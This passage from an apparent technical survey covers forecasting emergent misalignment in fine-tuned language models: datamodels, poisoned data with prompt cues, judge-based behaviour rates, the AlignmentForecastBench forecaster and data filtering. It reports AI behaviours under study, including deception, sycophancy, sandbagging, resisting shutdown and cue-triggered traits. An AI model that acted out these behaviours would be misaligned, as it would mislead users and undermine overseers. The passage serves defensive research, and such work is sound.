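Here a measures how well the training gradient aligns with the validation gradient, and b measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose one dataset has a = 5 and b = 20, and another has a = 4 and b = 4. The first lowers the loss more at η = 0.01 (0.049 against 0.040), but the second lowers it more at η = 0.2 (0.72 against 0.60). With a tiny learning rate, the curvature term is negligible, so the ranking of datasets depends on a, and that ranking seems fairly stable across model sizes.

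Training small models at a tiny learning rate might make behaviour harder to predict, because a model trained this way barely changes and may never reach the point at which something like emergent misalignment appears. The evidence that data has similar effects at different scales is about loss, and no comparable study covers behaviour rates.

### When effects don't add up

A linear datamodel assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. This assumption is far from true for the bad career advice. If the effects were additive, a random 5% of the examples would produce about 5% of the misalignment, or about 2 points. But Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than training on everything, so each example matters much less once the model has trained on a few hundred others like it.

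Examples of different kinds can also change each other's effects. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, studied poisoned data, in which every example shows an unwanted trait and has a particular cue in its prompt. In several of their experiments, training on poisoned data alone had little effect, but adding clean examples of the same task without the cue made models show the trait when the cue appeared. In a harmless version, where the trait was answering in German, models did so 0% of the time when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and up to 59% of the time when it was mixed.

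Clarke and colleagues argue that training on the poisoned data mostly ties the trait to the task, because the task and the cue always occur together there. The clean examples show the same task without the trait, which makes the cue the better predictor of the trait. Their small regression model reproduces the rise and fall, but it doesn't explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works without any clean data.

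No additive datamodel can represent this, because it would predict no effect from combining two groups that each have no effect alone. The Olmix formula can't represent it either, because its prediction can only rise or only fall as one kind of data replaces another. Boosted trees could fit the peak if some runs used mixtures near it.

The usual test on held-out subsets might not expose the problem. In a pool of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned examples, almost every random half is between 47% and 53% poisoned. A datamodel could predict the results of training on such halves well and still be completely wrong about a model trained only on the poisoned examples. The runs need to vary the proportions widely, as RegMix's did, and the regression needs terms for pairs. Twenty groups form 190 pairs, and a few hundred runs might be enough to estimate their terms, but 6,000 separate examples form about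 18 million pairs.

### New content

A datamodel can make predictions only for subsets of its own pool, even if it includes every interaction. In the toy case, the six runs give no way to estimate a weight for a fifth example, E, because the regression doesn't use the content of the examples. The hospital could use a datamodel to decide which of its existing clinical answers to drop, but not to judge a new batch from another hospital.

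Mixture regression has the same limit for new domains. Chen and colleagues faced it repeatedly because the Olmo datasets kept changing. They kept the relative proportions of the unchanged domains and fitted only the rest, which took 74% fewer small runs than starting over and preserved 95% of the benefit. Each new domain still needed some runs of its own. Predicting the effect of new data before any such runs requires inputs calculated from the data's content, such as dataset-level features or the projection of each example onto directions inside the model that correspond to traits.

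## Measuring a behaviour and relating it across domains

Training software records the loss automatically, but to measure how often a model shows a behaviour, a team has to choose the prompts, define the behaviour and decide who or what will judge the answers. These choices can change the measured rate by as much as fine-tuning does.

### From answers to a rate

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether fine-tuning makes its model give dangerous advice. It fixes a list of prompts, samples answers from the model before fine-tuning, and passes each answer to a judge, another language model with a rubric. The rubric defines what counts as dangerous, such as telling a patient to stop a prescribed drug without asking a doctor. The rate is the share of answers the judge marks as dangerous. After fine-tuning, the hospital repeats the process with the same prompts, sampling settings, rubric and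 judge.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It has 3,202 test items, and two judge models from different companies score each answer from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and, separately, for coherence. Incoherent answers are discarded, and a behaviour score below 30 counts as misaligned. Refusing to help with a weapon counts as aligned, since it is the right answer. Refusals to answer factual questions are discarded because they give no evidence about whether the model would have made something up.

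To separate the effect of bad answers from the effect of fine-tuning in general, Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, for 12 of their 13 datasets. They also removed test items on the subject of the training data. They report the change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to increase:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

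If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 77% after, the shift is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. A rise from 0% to 43% gives the same shift. A meta-dataset should therefore store both rates, because nobody can recover them from the shift alone.

### How far off a rate can be

Suppose the true rate is 10% and the hospital samples 200 responses. The standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.021

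or 2.1 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually be between 6% and 14%. A comparison of two such rates, one before training and one after, has a standard error of 3.0 points, and a change of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. Halving the error takes four times as many responses.

This calculation assumes 200 independent responses, but ten answers to each of 20 prompts are not independent. When Schreiber and Goldstein compared GPT-4o trained on insecure and secure code, the gap in alignment scores was 32 points on a question about the model's one wish and 2 points on a question from a user fed up with her husband. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), standard errors that allowed for related questions were sometimes three or more times the naive ones. It's usually better to use 200 prompts once than 20 prompts ten times. If every run answers the same prompts, an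 unlucky choice of prompts doesn't add random noise between runs, but the predictor learns about those prompts and not about dangerous advice in general.

Judges also make mistakes, and more responses won't fix that. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge model caught 85.1% of the responses that people had labelled misaligned and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. With those error rates, on average,

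measured rate = 0.851 × true rate + 0.011 × (1 − true rate)

A true rate of 10% is measured as 9.5%, but a true rate of 1% is measured as 1.9%, almost twice as high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating the true rate from the measured one, here as (measured rate − 0.011)/0.84, and widening the confidence interval because the judge's error rates are also estimates. The correction assumes that those error rates are the same before and after training, which may be false if fine-tuning changes the model's style.

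Switching judges or moving a threshold can greatly change the measured misalignment rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored identical responses under different judges and threshold rules and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are odd but harmless, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A meta-dataset that combined rates from different studies would therefore contain large differences unrelated to the runs.

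### Why one rate isn't a disposition

Even a precise rate describes only one behaviour in one setting. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions from the original emergent-misalignment study. In 68% of these pairs, the models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight EMERGE behaviours, most often deception. The misalignment rate on the eight questions correlated well with the average shift (0.84), but it did not indicate which behaviours had changed.

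A test can miss a behaviour completely if its prompts don't resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told the model to write its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, the rate was 22.3%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a *fishing* trip were misaligned.

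So a claim about a disposition needs to be supported by rates measured in several subjects and formats, including some that resemble the training data. That takes a lot of testing. If rates in different domains were related in a regular way, a team could measure the rate in one domain and estimate the others.

### A straight line between two domains

Researchers had already found such a relationship in image classifiers. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested over 3,000 models on images like their training data and on images that differed in some way. They plotted each model's two accuracies after a probit transform, which replaces a rate with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. The probits of 10%, 50% and 90% are −1.28, 0 and 1.28. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 98% to 99% becomes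 about eleven times as large as the step from 50% to 51%.

On this scale, the accuracies of 1,060 models on one standard set of photos and on a newly collected version lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.997. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line but not off it. But on tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, and *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relationship stayed curved on datasets with misleading correlations.

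Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues applied the same idea to behaviour in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026). They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which isn't a transformer. Each run taught a model one of two personas (consistent patterns of behaviour). For the unsafe persona, they trained on dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports and tested the models on both subjects as well as cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social life. For the sycophantic persona, they trained on legal or medical answers that agreed with users' mistakes and tested the models on law, medicine, finance, security and sports.

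They varied the learning rate from 0.00000001 to 0.01 on all five models, and compared training all the weights with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256. On the larger Qwen model they also varied the number of examples (2,048 to 6,144), the epochs, the batch size and the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. A judge model labelled every answer. For each pair of subjects, they then fitted

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

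where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, α is the intercept and β is the slope. A rate of exactly zero has no finite probit, so they add half a count, turning 0 out of 256 into 0.5 out of 257.

Take an illustrative line with an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.6.

| In-domain rate | Its probit | −0.5 + 0.6 × probit | Predicted out-of-domain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.27 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
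| 90% | 1.28 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.90 | 81% |

If the hospital's model gave dangerous answers to half of the clinical questions, the line would predict dangerous answers to about 31% of DIY questions. The line has only one feature and two constants, so it is about the simplest predictor of behaviour that could be fitted to past runs.

### How well the line predicts a new model

With all five models pooled, the line fitted well, with an R² of at least 0.9 on all 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison (ten for unsafe advice and four for sycophancy) and 0.97 from medicine to DIY. As with TuneAhead, a wide spread of outcomes helped produce the high R². Across the range of learning rates, some runs hardly learned the persona and others showed it almost every time.

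A fairer test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for every model and every pair of subjects, including four more pairs for sycophancy.

| Prediction for a model left out | Unsafe | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Median RMSE (percentage points) | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Tests with negative R² | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |

The two personas have very different R² values but almost the same size of error, probably because the sycophancy rates varied more. Sycophancy also spread so completely that most of its fitted lines were close to "out-of-domain rate equals in-domain rate", so using the in-domain rate as the prediction would probably have worked nearly as well as any fit. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that sycophancy showed up more strongly across subjects than a malicious persona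 did.

With an error of 10 points, the actual rate could easily be 20% or 40% when the prediction is 31%. Sampling error explains little of this, since it is only about 3 points for 205 answers at that rate. The line is useful for spotting runs whose bad behaviour has spread widely, but it can't show that a model is safe in an untested domain.

OLMo was the clearest exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. Its rate on cooking questions also barely changed, and the line fitted to the other models missed by 14.3 points there (R² = −6.81). A team with a new base model should complete a few runs on it before trusting a line fitted to other models.

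The choice of judge affected the rates much more than it affected the line. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers under both their own rubric and the one from the original emergent-misalignment study. Their rubric marked 25.4% of the answers as unsafe, while the older one marked 4.3%. They also fitted lines for medicine and DIY under three combinations of judge and rubric, and the slopes were all between about 0.56 and 0.70, with R² between 0.90 and 0.97. The linear relationship doesn't seem to depend on one particular judge, but a team still can't mix rates from two rubrics in one fit.

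### Which layers to train

Most of the recipe had little effect on the slope. On the larger Qwen model, changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay moved it by at most 0.13. These settings reduced the behaviour's spread mainly by making the model learn less of it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with training loss. Models that fitted their harmful training data better were usually more misaligned elsewhere, and changing the learning-rate schedule produced no run that was clearly better aligned at the same loss.

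Learning slightly less can still be worthwhile, because a small drop from near 100% is a large drop on the probit scale. On the illustrative line, lowering the in-domain rate from 99% to 95% lowers the out-of-domain rate from 81% to 69%. This might help explain why Schreiber and Goldstein could remove 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment by cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default, while keeping 97.7% of its insecure-coding performance.

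The slope for unsafe advice does depend on *which* layers are trained. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models.

Because the intercept changes too, a lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread to other domains, so they also matched pairs of runs with nearly equal in-domain rates. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points. Among pairs with both in-domain rates at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. A predictor of unsafe behaviour should therefore include the trained layers as a feature, while the LoRA rank may add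 little once the in-domain rate is known.

### Spread, not onset

The in-domain rate has to be measured on the finished model, so the line can estimate how far a behaviour has spread but can't predict whether training will produce it. The hospital can use the line to reduce testing, but it still has to train the model first.

A team could first predict the in-domain rate from the data and the recipe, then put that prediction into the line. Any error in the prediction would carry over. If the predicted in-domain rate is 50% and the real one is 70%, the illustrative line gives 31% instead of 43%. The line's own error of about 10 points would be added to that.

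The study also covers a fairly easy case, in which the training answers consistently showed the persona and the tests looked for the same kind of behaviour on another subject. Real data is more likely to contain a few bad answers among many good ones. Models trained on Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures misbehaved often when prompts resembled the insecure code and almost never otherwise, which suggests that mixed data could change the line a lot. Going from insecure code to praise for Nazis is also a bigger jump than going from bad medical advice to bad DIY advice, and nobody has shown that one line fits both.

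### Warning signs during the run

Even if onset is hard to predict before training, early changes in behaviour might give some warning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on one clean and two flawed versions each of medical and maths data, testing the model every two steps. On the flawed medical data, hallucination (making up facts) rose from step 2, while malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16. Park et al. suggest monitoring hallucination as an early warning.

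The length of the warning is unclear. Park and colleagues report 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps, but the gap between the two onsets can't be that long if malicious answers had begun by step 16. Going by the onset steps, the warning lasted 12 to 14 steps, in runs of several hundred steps.

False alarms are a bigger problem. On the flawed maths data, scores for hallucination rose above 60 out of 100, while scores for malicious behaviour stayed below 1. Wang and colleagues found that any fine-tuning increases hallucination, harmful or not, so they subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code. The hospital would need a similar control run on data it knows to be good. Even then, the evidence for the warning comes from one model and a few runs, and Park and colleagues didn't test whether acting on the warning helps.

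To see what stopping early would achieve, Schreiber and Goldstein searched each run for the last checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, this checkpoint had at least 90% of the coding skill. Its position ranged from step 8 to step 36 of about 40, and for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another. A team therefore can't choose the stopping point in advance and has to keep testing during the run. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, try to avoid those tests by tracking the model's internal activations.

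Stopping early didn't work for the reckless medical advice task. On average, misalignment appeared after 39% of the task learning, and no checkpoint had both 90% of the skill and unchanged alignment. That makes sense, because a model that has learned to give reckless medical advice has already learned much of what the alignment test measures.

A checkpoint can also pass the test and still be unsafe. "Not significantly more misaligned" may only mean that 720 sampled completions were too few to detect a small rise. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts on the early-stopped Qwen3-235B, it behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

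## Forecasting misalignment by reading the training data

All the methods in the previous section need a model that has at least started training. For SFT, a team can instead read the training data, or have a language model read it, and predict how the data will change the model.

A forecaster has to judge what the answers in the training data imply about the assistant that gives them, not only whether the answers are bad. Betley's team found no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The post *emergent misalignment and emergent alignment* suggests that the user's explanation keeps the training from evoking the idea of malice. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which instead predicts from a model's internal activations, states that neither frontier models nor human annotators can spot such signals in the data. The results below are more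 encouraging, but only when a language model's reading of the data is combined with records of past runs.

### A benchmark of 5,000 forecasts

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues introduce AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark of just over 5,000 questions. Each question combines a target model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception, sycophancy or resisting shutdown. The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, but not all 8,704 combinations, because they didn't train every model on every dataset.

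Each dataset has 1,000 examples. Ten of the datasets each teach one failure in one subject. In the business dataset, the assistant warmly endorses plans with flawed premises. In the coding dataset, it sandbags, playing down its own ability and handing over shallow solutions. The medical dataset is full of invented statistics. GPT-4o wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues kept an answer only if GPT-5 could identify the failure in it and a GPT-5 monitor predicted that a strict safety reviewer would let it through.

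Six more datasets contain verified answers on subjects such as law and music theory. The other sixteen start from Dolci and UltraChat, two public collections of ordinary instruction and chat data. In ten of the sixteen, between 10% and 50% of the rows show a failure that Chen and colleagues added.

Each model is trained for three epochs, using one set of hyperparameters, chosen for general performance, for all its datasets. A forecaster fitted to these runs therefore can't learn that a lower learning rate reduces the risk of misalignment, even though Schreiber and Goldstein removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment by lowering it.

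The 2,336 training questions cover the 12 weaker models and 20 datasets. The 426 test questions cover the five strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and nine other datasets, so both the model and the data are new. This split is much stricter than TuneAhead's, but the 426 questions come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, and six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat. The only failures deliberately added to the test data are sycophancy and sandbagging.

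### Turning 200 questions into a yes or no

Chen and colleagues measure each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a realistic situation and offers four replies, exactly one of which is misaligned. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and GPT-5.4 removed those that were ambiguous or unrealistic. Chen and colleagues also dropped a question if any of three frontier models chose the misaligned reply more than 20% of the time.

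The target model answers every question 20 times before training and 20 times after, which gives two rates per question. The label is "yes" if the change meets two conditions:

1. The rates rise consistently. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the change on each question, ranks the changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases by more than chance would explain (p < 0.05). Comparing each question with itself removes the differences in difficulty between questions.
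2. The average rise is larger than the drift that harmless training causes. The floor is μ + Kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's average change on that failure after training on the six clean datasets. K is the smallest multiplier that lets through at most 5% of clean runs kept out of the calculation.

Suppose a model chooses the sycophantic reply 3% of the time before training and 6% after. If clean data raises that rate by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and K is 2, the floor is 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4 points. The 3-point rise exceeds the floor. Without a floor, a consistent rise of half a point could count as a failure, because a test with 200 paired questions can detect very small changes.

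Some of the accepted changes are still tiny, because a few models barely drift on clean data and so have a floor close to zero. Excluding runs on clean data, 15% of the "yes" labels come from an average rise of less than 1 point. A "yes" therefore means that the change was measurable, but the behaviour may still be rare.

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues simulated resampling the answers, and about 2% of the labels changed. The simulation doesn't cover retraining with another seed, and retraining did change the conclusion for Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code.

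### From a reading to a probability

Their best forecaster, which they call the decomposed forecaster, splits the work between two language models and a small regression.

GPT-5 acts as an auditor, with tools for sampling and searching the dataset. It reads 100 to 200 rows and writes a report of at most 200 words on any problematic patterns, how common they are, and whether some cue in the prompts triggers them. It isn't told the target model or the failure mode, so the same report is used for every target model and failure mode. For the business dataset, the auditor estimated that 98 to 100% of the answers agreed with the user's premise and that 60 to 70% gave hedged approval to risky or dubious tactics.

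A reader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the report, some raw rows and the definition of one failure mode. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for coherence, meaning how far the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional rather than like random error. The average of five readings is the feature γ. A second feature, B, is the highest γ that the dataset receives for any failure mode, and Chen and colleagues use it to measure how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour in general. (The reader also scores the data for breadth, but the regression doesn't use that score.)

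The other two features require no reading. They are α, the failure mode's base rate in the training questions, and b, which reflects how often the target model chose the misaligned replies for that failure mode before training.

A logistic regression joins the four:

z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Each feature is measured in standard deviations from its mean across the training questions. If all four are average, z is −1.97 and the probability is 12%. If γ and B are each one standard deviation above average, the probability is 48%. If the failure is also one standard deviation more common than average, the probability rises to 71%.

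Boosted trees and neural networks are more flexible than the regression, and they predicted better on new datasets with familiar models, reaching an AUROC of up to 0.95 compared with 0.92. On the stronger test models they did worse, with 0.74 to 0.77 compared with 0.79 for the regression. Boosted trees also did worse on larger models in the NCPL study. Chen and colleagues had chosen the regression beforehand by leaving out each of the 12 training models in turn, although its lead in that comparison was very small.

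### How good the forecasts are

On the test questions, the forecaster has an AUROC of 0.801, a balanced accuracy of 69.7% and a Brier score of 0.134. Balanced accuracy averages the share of "yes" cases and the share of "no" cases that the forecaster classifies correctly, so always answering "no" would get 50%.

Always forecasting the base rate of 22% would give a Brier score of about 0.17, so the forecaster reduces the squared error by a little under a quarter, which is a modest improvement. If the forecaster were equally accurate on failures and non-failures, then among 100 questions it would catch about 15 of the 22 failures and raise 24 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

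The forecasts scored slightly better when Chen and colleagues counted only rises of more than 2 points as failures, with an AUROC of 0.828 and a Brier score of 0.118. Part of the improvement in Brier score is automatic, because failures are rarer under this rule, which also lowers the score for always forecasting the base rate to 0.154.

The probabilities are fairly well calibrated, differing from the observed failure rates by about 5 percentage points on average. The accuracy on other models and datasets is less certain. Across 200 random splits that held out both models and datasets, the AUROC was usually between 0.71 and 0.90, so a single figure from 27 model and dataset pairs greatly understates the uncertainty.

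| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the four features | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the same four features | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Three frontier models given results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 | – |
| Failure mode's base rate alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling fine-tuned on past labels | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted | 0.48 to 0.65 | – |
| Target model forecasting its own change | 0.448 | – |
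| Always forecasting 22% | 0.5 | 0.173 |

All 17 prompted frontier models ranked the cases worse than a baseline that used only how often each failure had occurred in past runs. The models saw up to 100 rows of the data, the definition of the failure, sample questions, the target's rates before training and the labelling rule in words. Chen and colleagues tested two models with up to 350 rows, but the extra rows didn't help.

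Their prompt lacked that list, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Once GPT-5.6 Sol had all four features, it ranked the cases almost as well as the regression. Its probabilities were still poor, with a Brier score of 0.206, which is worse than always forecasting 22%. A team that only wants to order its datasets by risk could use such a model directly. To decide whether a particular risk is acceptable, the team would need the regression, or at least a way to correct the model's probabilities using past outcomes.

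People might not do better. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested a related task, choosing which behaviour a dataset would induce. Machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time and a frontier model 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The target models couldn't forecast their own changes either. Their AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. This doesn't show that they lack self-knowledge in particular, because they are weaker than the models used as forecasters and may be bad at forecasting in general.

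Inkling is an open model from Thinking Machines. Training it on past questions and their yes-or-no labels raised its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.682. Training it on its own written reasoning lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.542, but the comparison is unfair because the reasoning data contained half the natural share of "yes" cases. Chen and colleagues kept only reasoning that ended near the correct answer, and Inkling tended to underestimate the risk, so they had usable reasoning for 34% of the "yes" cases and 87% of the "no" cases.

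Results from weaker models on the same dataset were more useful. They raised the scores of three frontier models from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model. Getting such results for a new dataset requires training at least one small model on it. A team that does this could also add the outcome to the regression as a fifth feature, which would combine both kinds of evidence.

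The regression stopped improving at about 1,000 training questions, which isn't surprising because it fits only 16 base rates and five constants. The plateau doesn't show that the regression would do as well with only enough runs to supply 1,000 questions. Chen and colleagues removed questions at random, and each run supplies about 15, so a random 1,000 would still include questions from nearly all 154 training pairs of model and dataset. To find out whether more varied data would help, they would have to remove whole datasets.

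### General corruption and particular failures

α is the only feature that the others can't replace. Removing it lowers the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.655 (these versions used slightly less training data than the headline one). B, which measures the data's general push towards misbehaviour, has by far the largest weight, but removing it raises the AUROC slightly, to 0.809. Removing γ instead gives 0.802, and removing both gives 0.736. B and γ can replace each other because they have a correlation of 0.97. This correlation also explains the negative weight on γ, which doesn't mean that data showing a failure more coherently is safer.

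γ and B have a correlation of 0.97, which is strange because they should measure different things. γ concerns one failure mode, while B is the dataset's highest score on any failure mode. For the two to correlate this strongly, the reader must be giving each dataset similar scores for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, so its scores provide little more information than a single number per dataset would.

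Chen and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately within each failure mode and within each dataset, which shows what that number is good for.

| Features | All cases | Within one failure mode | Within one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| α and b | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| α, b and B | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |

Reading the data raises the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.800 when the forecaster compares datasets on a single failure mode, which is the comparison that matters to somebody choosing between datasets. It doesn't help when the forecaster compares failure modes within a single dataset. If the hospital submitted its clinical answers, the forecaster could usefully estimate their overall risk, but it would rank the possible failures mostly by how often they follow fine-tuning in general, so the order would be nearly the same for any dataset.

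Part of the reason is that failures do tend to occur together. A dataset's B has a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that became more common after training on it. But the effects also differ by dataset, and the forecaster fails to predict most of this variation. On GPT-4.1, each of the ten flawed datasets had its strongest effect on the failure it was written to teach.

The forecaster is almost as insensitive to the model. For a given dataset and failure mode, only b differs between target models. In the example with a 48% forecast, raising b from one standard deviation below average to one above would lower the probability only from 53% to 44%. The effect of b is also no longer statistically significant after allowing for questions that share a dataset. Insecure code affected Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models very differently, but this forecaster would have given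 all 12 similar probabilities.

How much that matters depends on how often models react differently to the same data. In the training questions, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes is specific to particular combinations of model and dataset, though this includes label noise. But Ye and colleagues found that 72% of datasets that induced a behaviour in one small model also did so in all five others they tried. So judging the data alone is a reasonable first screen, and a model's activations might supply the missing information about the model. Outsiders can't access the activations of closed models such as GPT-4.1, so Chen and colleagues couldn't use them for those models.

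### Removing the examples that cause the trouble

A forecast of misalignment is more useful if it also identifies which training rows to remove. Chen and colleagues first tested this on 1,000 rows of known origin. Half were harmless, a quarter came from the sycophantic business data, and a quarter came from the sandbagging coding data. They asked a language model to flag the problematic rows, with and without the forecaster's findings in its prompt.

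Without the findings, it caught only 2% of the sandbagging rows, partly because the prompt listed signs such as unfounded confidence, which is nearly the opposite of sandbagging. A neutral prompt raised the share to 9%, and the forecaster's findings raised it to 21%, which still left most of the sandbagging rows in place.

The full filter forecasts the probability of each failure, picks the failures above the level for harmless data, and uses a classifier to remove the rows that show them. It repeats this on the remaining data until no failure is above that level.

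The filter removed 244 of 1,000 ordinary UltraChat rows that had already passed content moderation. Chen and colleagues trained four models on the rest and measured the added misalignment, which is the average rise in the rate of misaligned choices over 15 failure modes, counting any fall as zero. All four models had less added misalignment than without filtering. For three of them, Chen and colleagues also tried removing 244 rows at random.

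| Added misalignment, in percentage points | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Only the reduction on Qwen3.5-4B is larger than the half-point that Chen and colleagues consider too small to matter for behaviour. The last column is worrying because there is no obvious reason why removing a random quarter of ordinary chat data should double one model's misalignment and nearly halve another's. Differences between runs could easily be as large as the effect of the filter, and repeating each condition with several seeds would show whether they are. On GPT-4.1, a second set of filtered data also did worse than random removal, so the filter may not work on that model.

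The filter worked better when Chen and colleagues gave it more to find by replacing 10% of the UltraChat rows with sycophantic ones. On this data, the filter reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron.

These results all come from multiple-choice questions, so Chen and colleagues also ran an open-ended test using Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one language model talks to the target in a simulated setting for up to 30 turns, and another rates the conversation from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. They ran 1,500 audits for each version of GPT-4.1. The model averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on unfiltered data, and 2.91 after training on forecast-filtered data. The difference of 0.04 between the last two could be due to chance. In shorter audits of 10 turns, the filtered version was no better than the unfiltered one.

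The filter may still be useful despite the audit's result, since training on unfiltered UltraChat had raised the score by only 0.13 and there was little to remove. Auditing the data with added sycophancy would have been a better test. The forecaster was fitted only to multiple-choice answers, so the audit also leaves open whether it can predict anything else. A model can pick the aligned reply from four options and still write something different when it answers without options.

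The two kinds of test sometimes agree. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the improvements that automated researchers made on safety benchmarks carried over to Petri's multi-turn audits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests and adversarial audits as separate measures, each with its own blind spots.

Chen and colleagues suggest using audits to label future training data. At 1,500 audits per run, labelling the 154 training pairs would take 231,000 conversations of up to 30 turns each, so a team would probably have to audit only a sample of the runs and use multiple-choice questions for the rest.

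## Forecasting behaviour from the model's internal activations

The training data alone gives little information about how one model's reaction to it will differ from another's. Some of that information may be in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token as the model reads text. Training adjusts the weights that produce these numbers, so what a model learns from an example depends partly on how it already represents that example.

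Some of what fine-tuning brings out seems to be present in the model beforehand. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in activation space corresponding to character traits form early in pretraining. Directions taken from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B strengthened the same traits when researchers added them to the activations of the finished chat model.

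Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations had much in common across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then removed these shared directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad data. None of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, so it isn't a practical fix.

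The choice of model also seems to matter most when the effect is hard to see in the text. Ye and colleagues asked three language models to pick the behaviour that each of their datasets had induced in a small model. The dataset induced the behaviour in all five other models 84% of the time when the guesses were right, and 53% of the time when all three were wrong.

### Projecting the training data onto a trait

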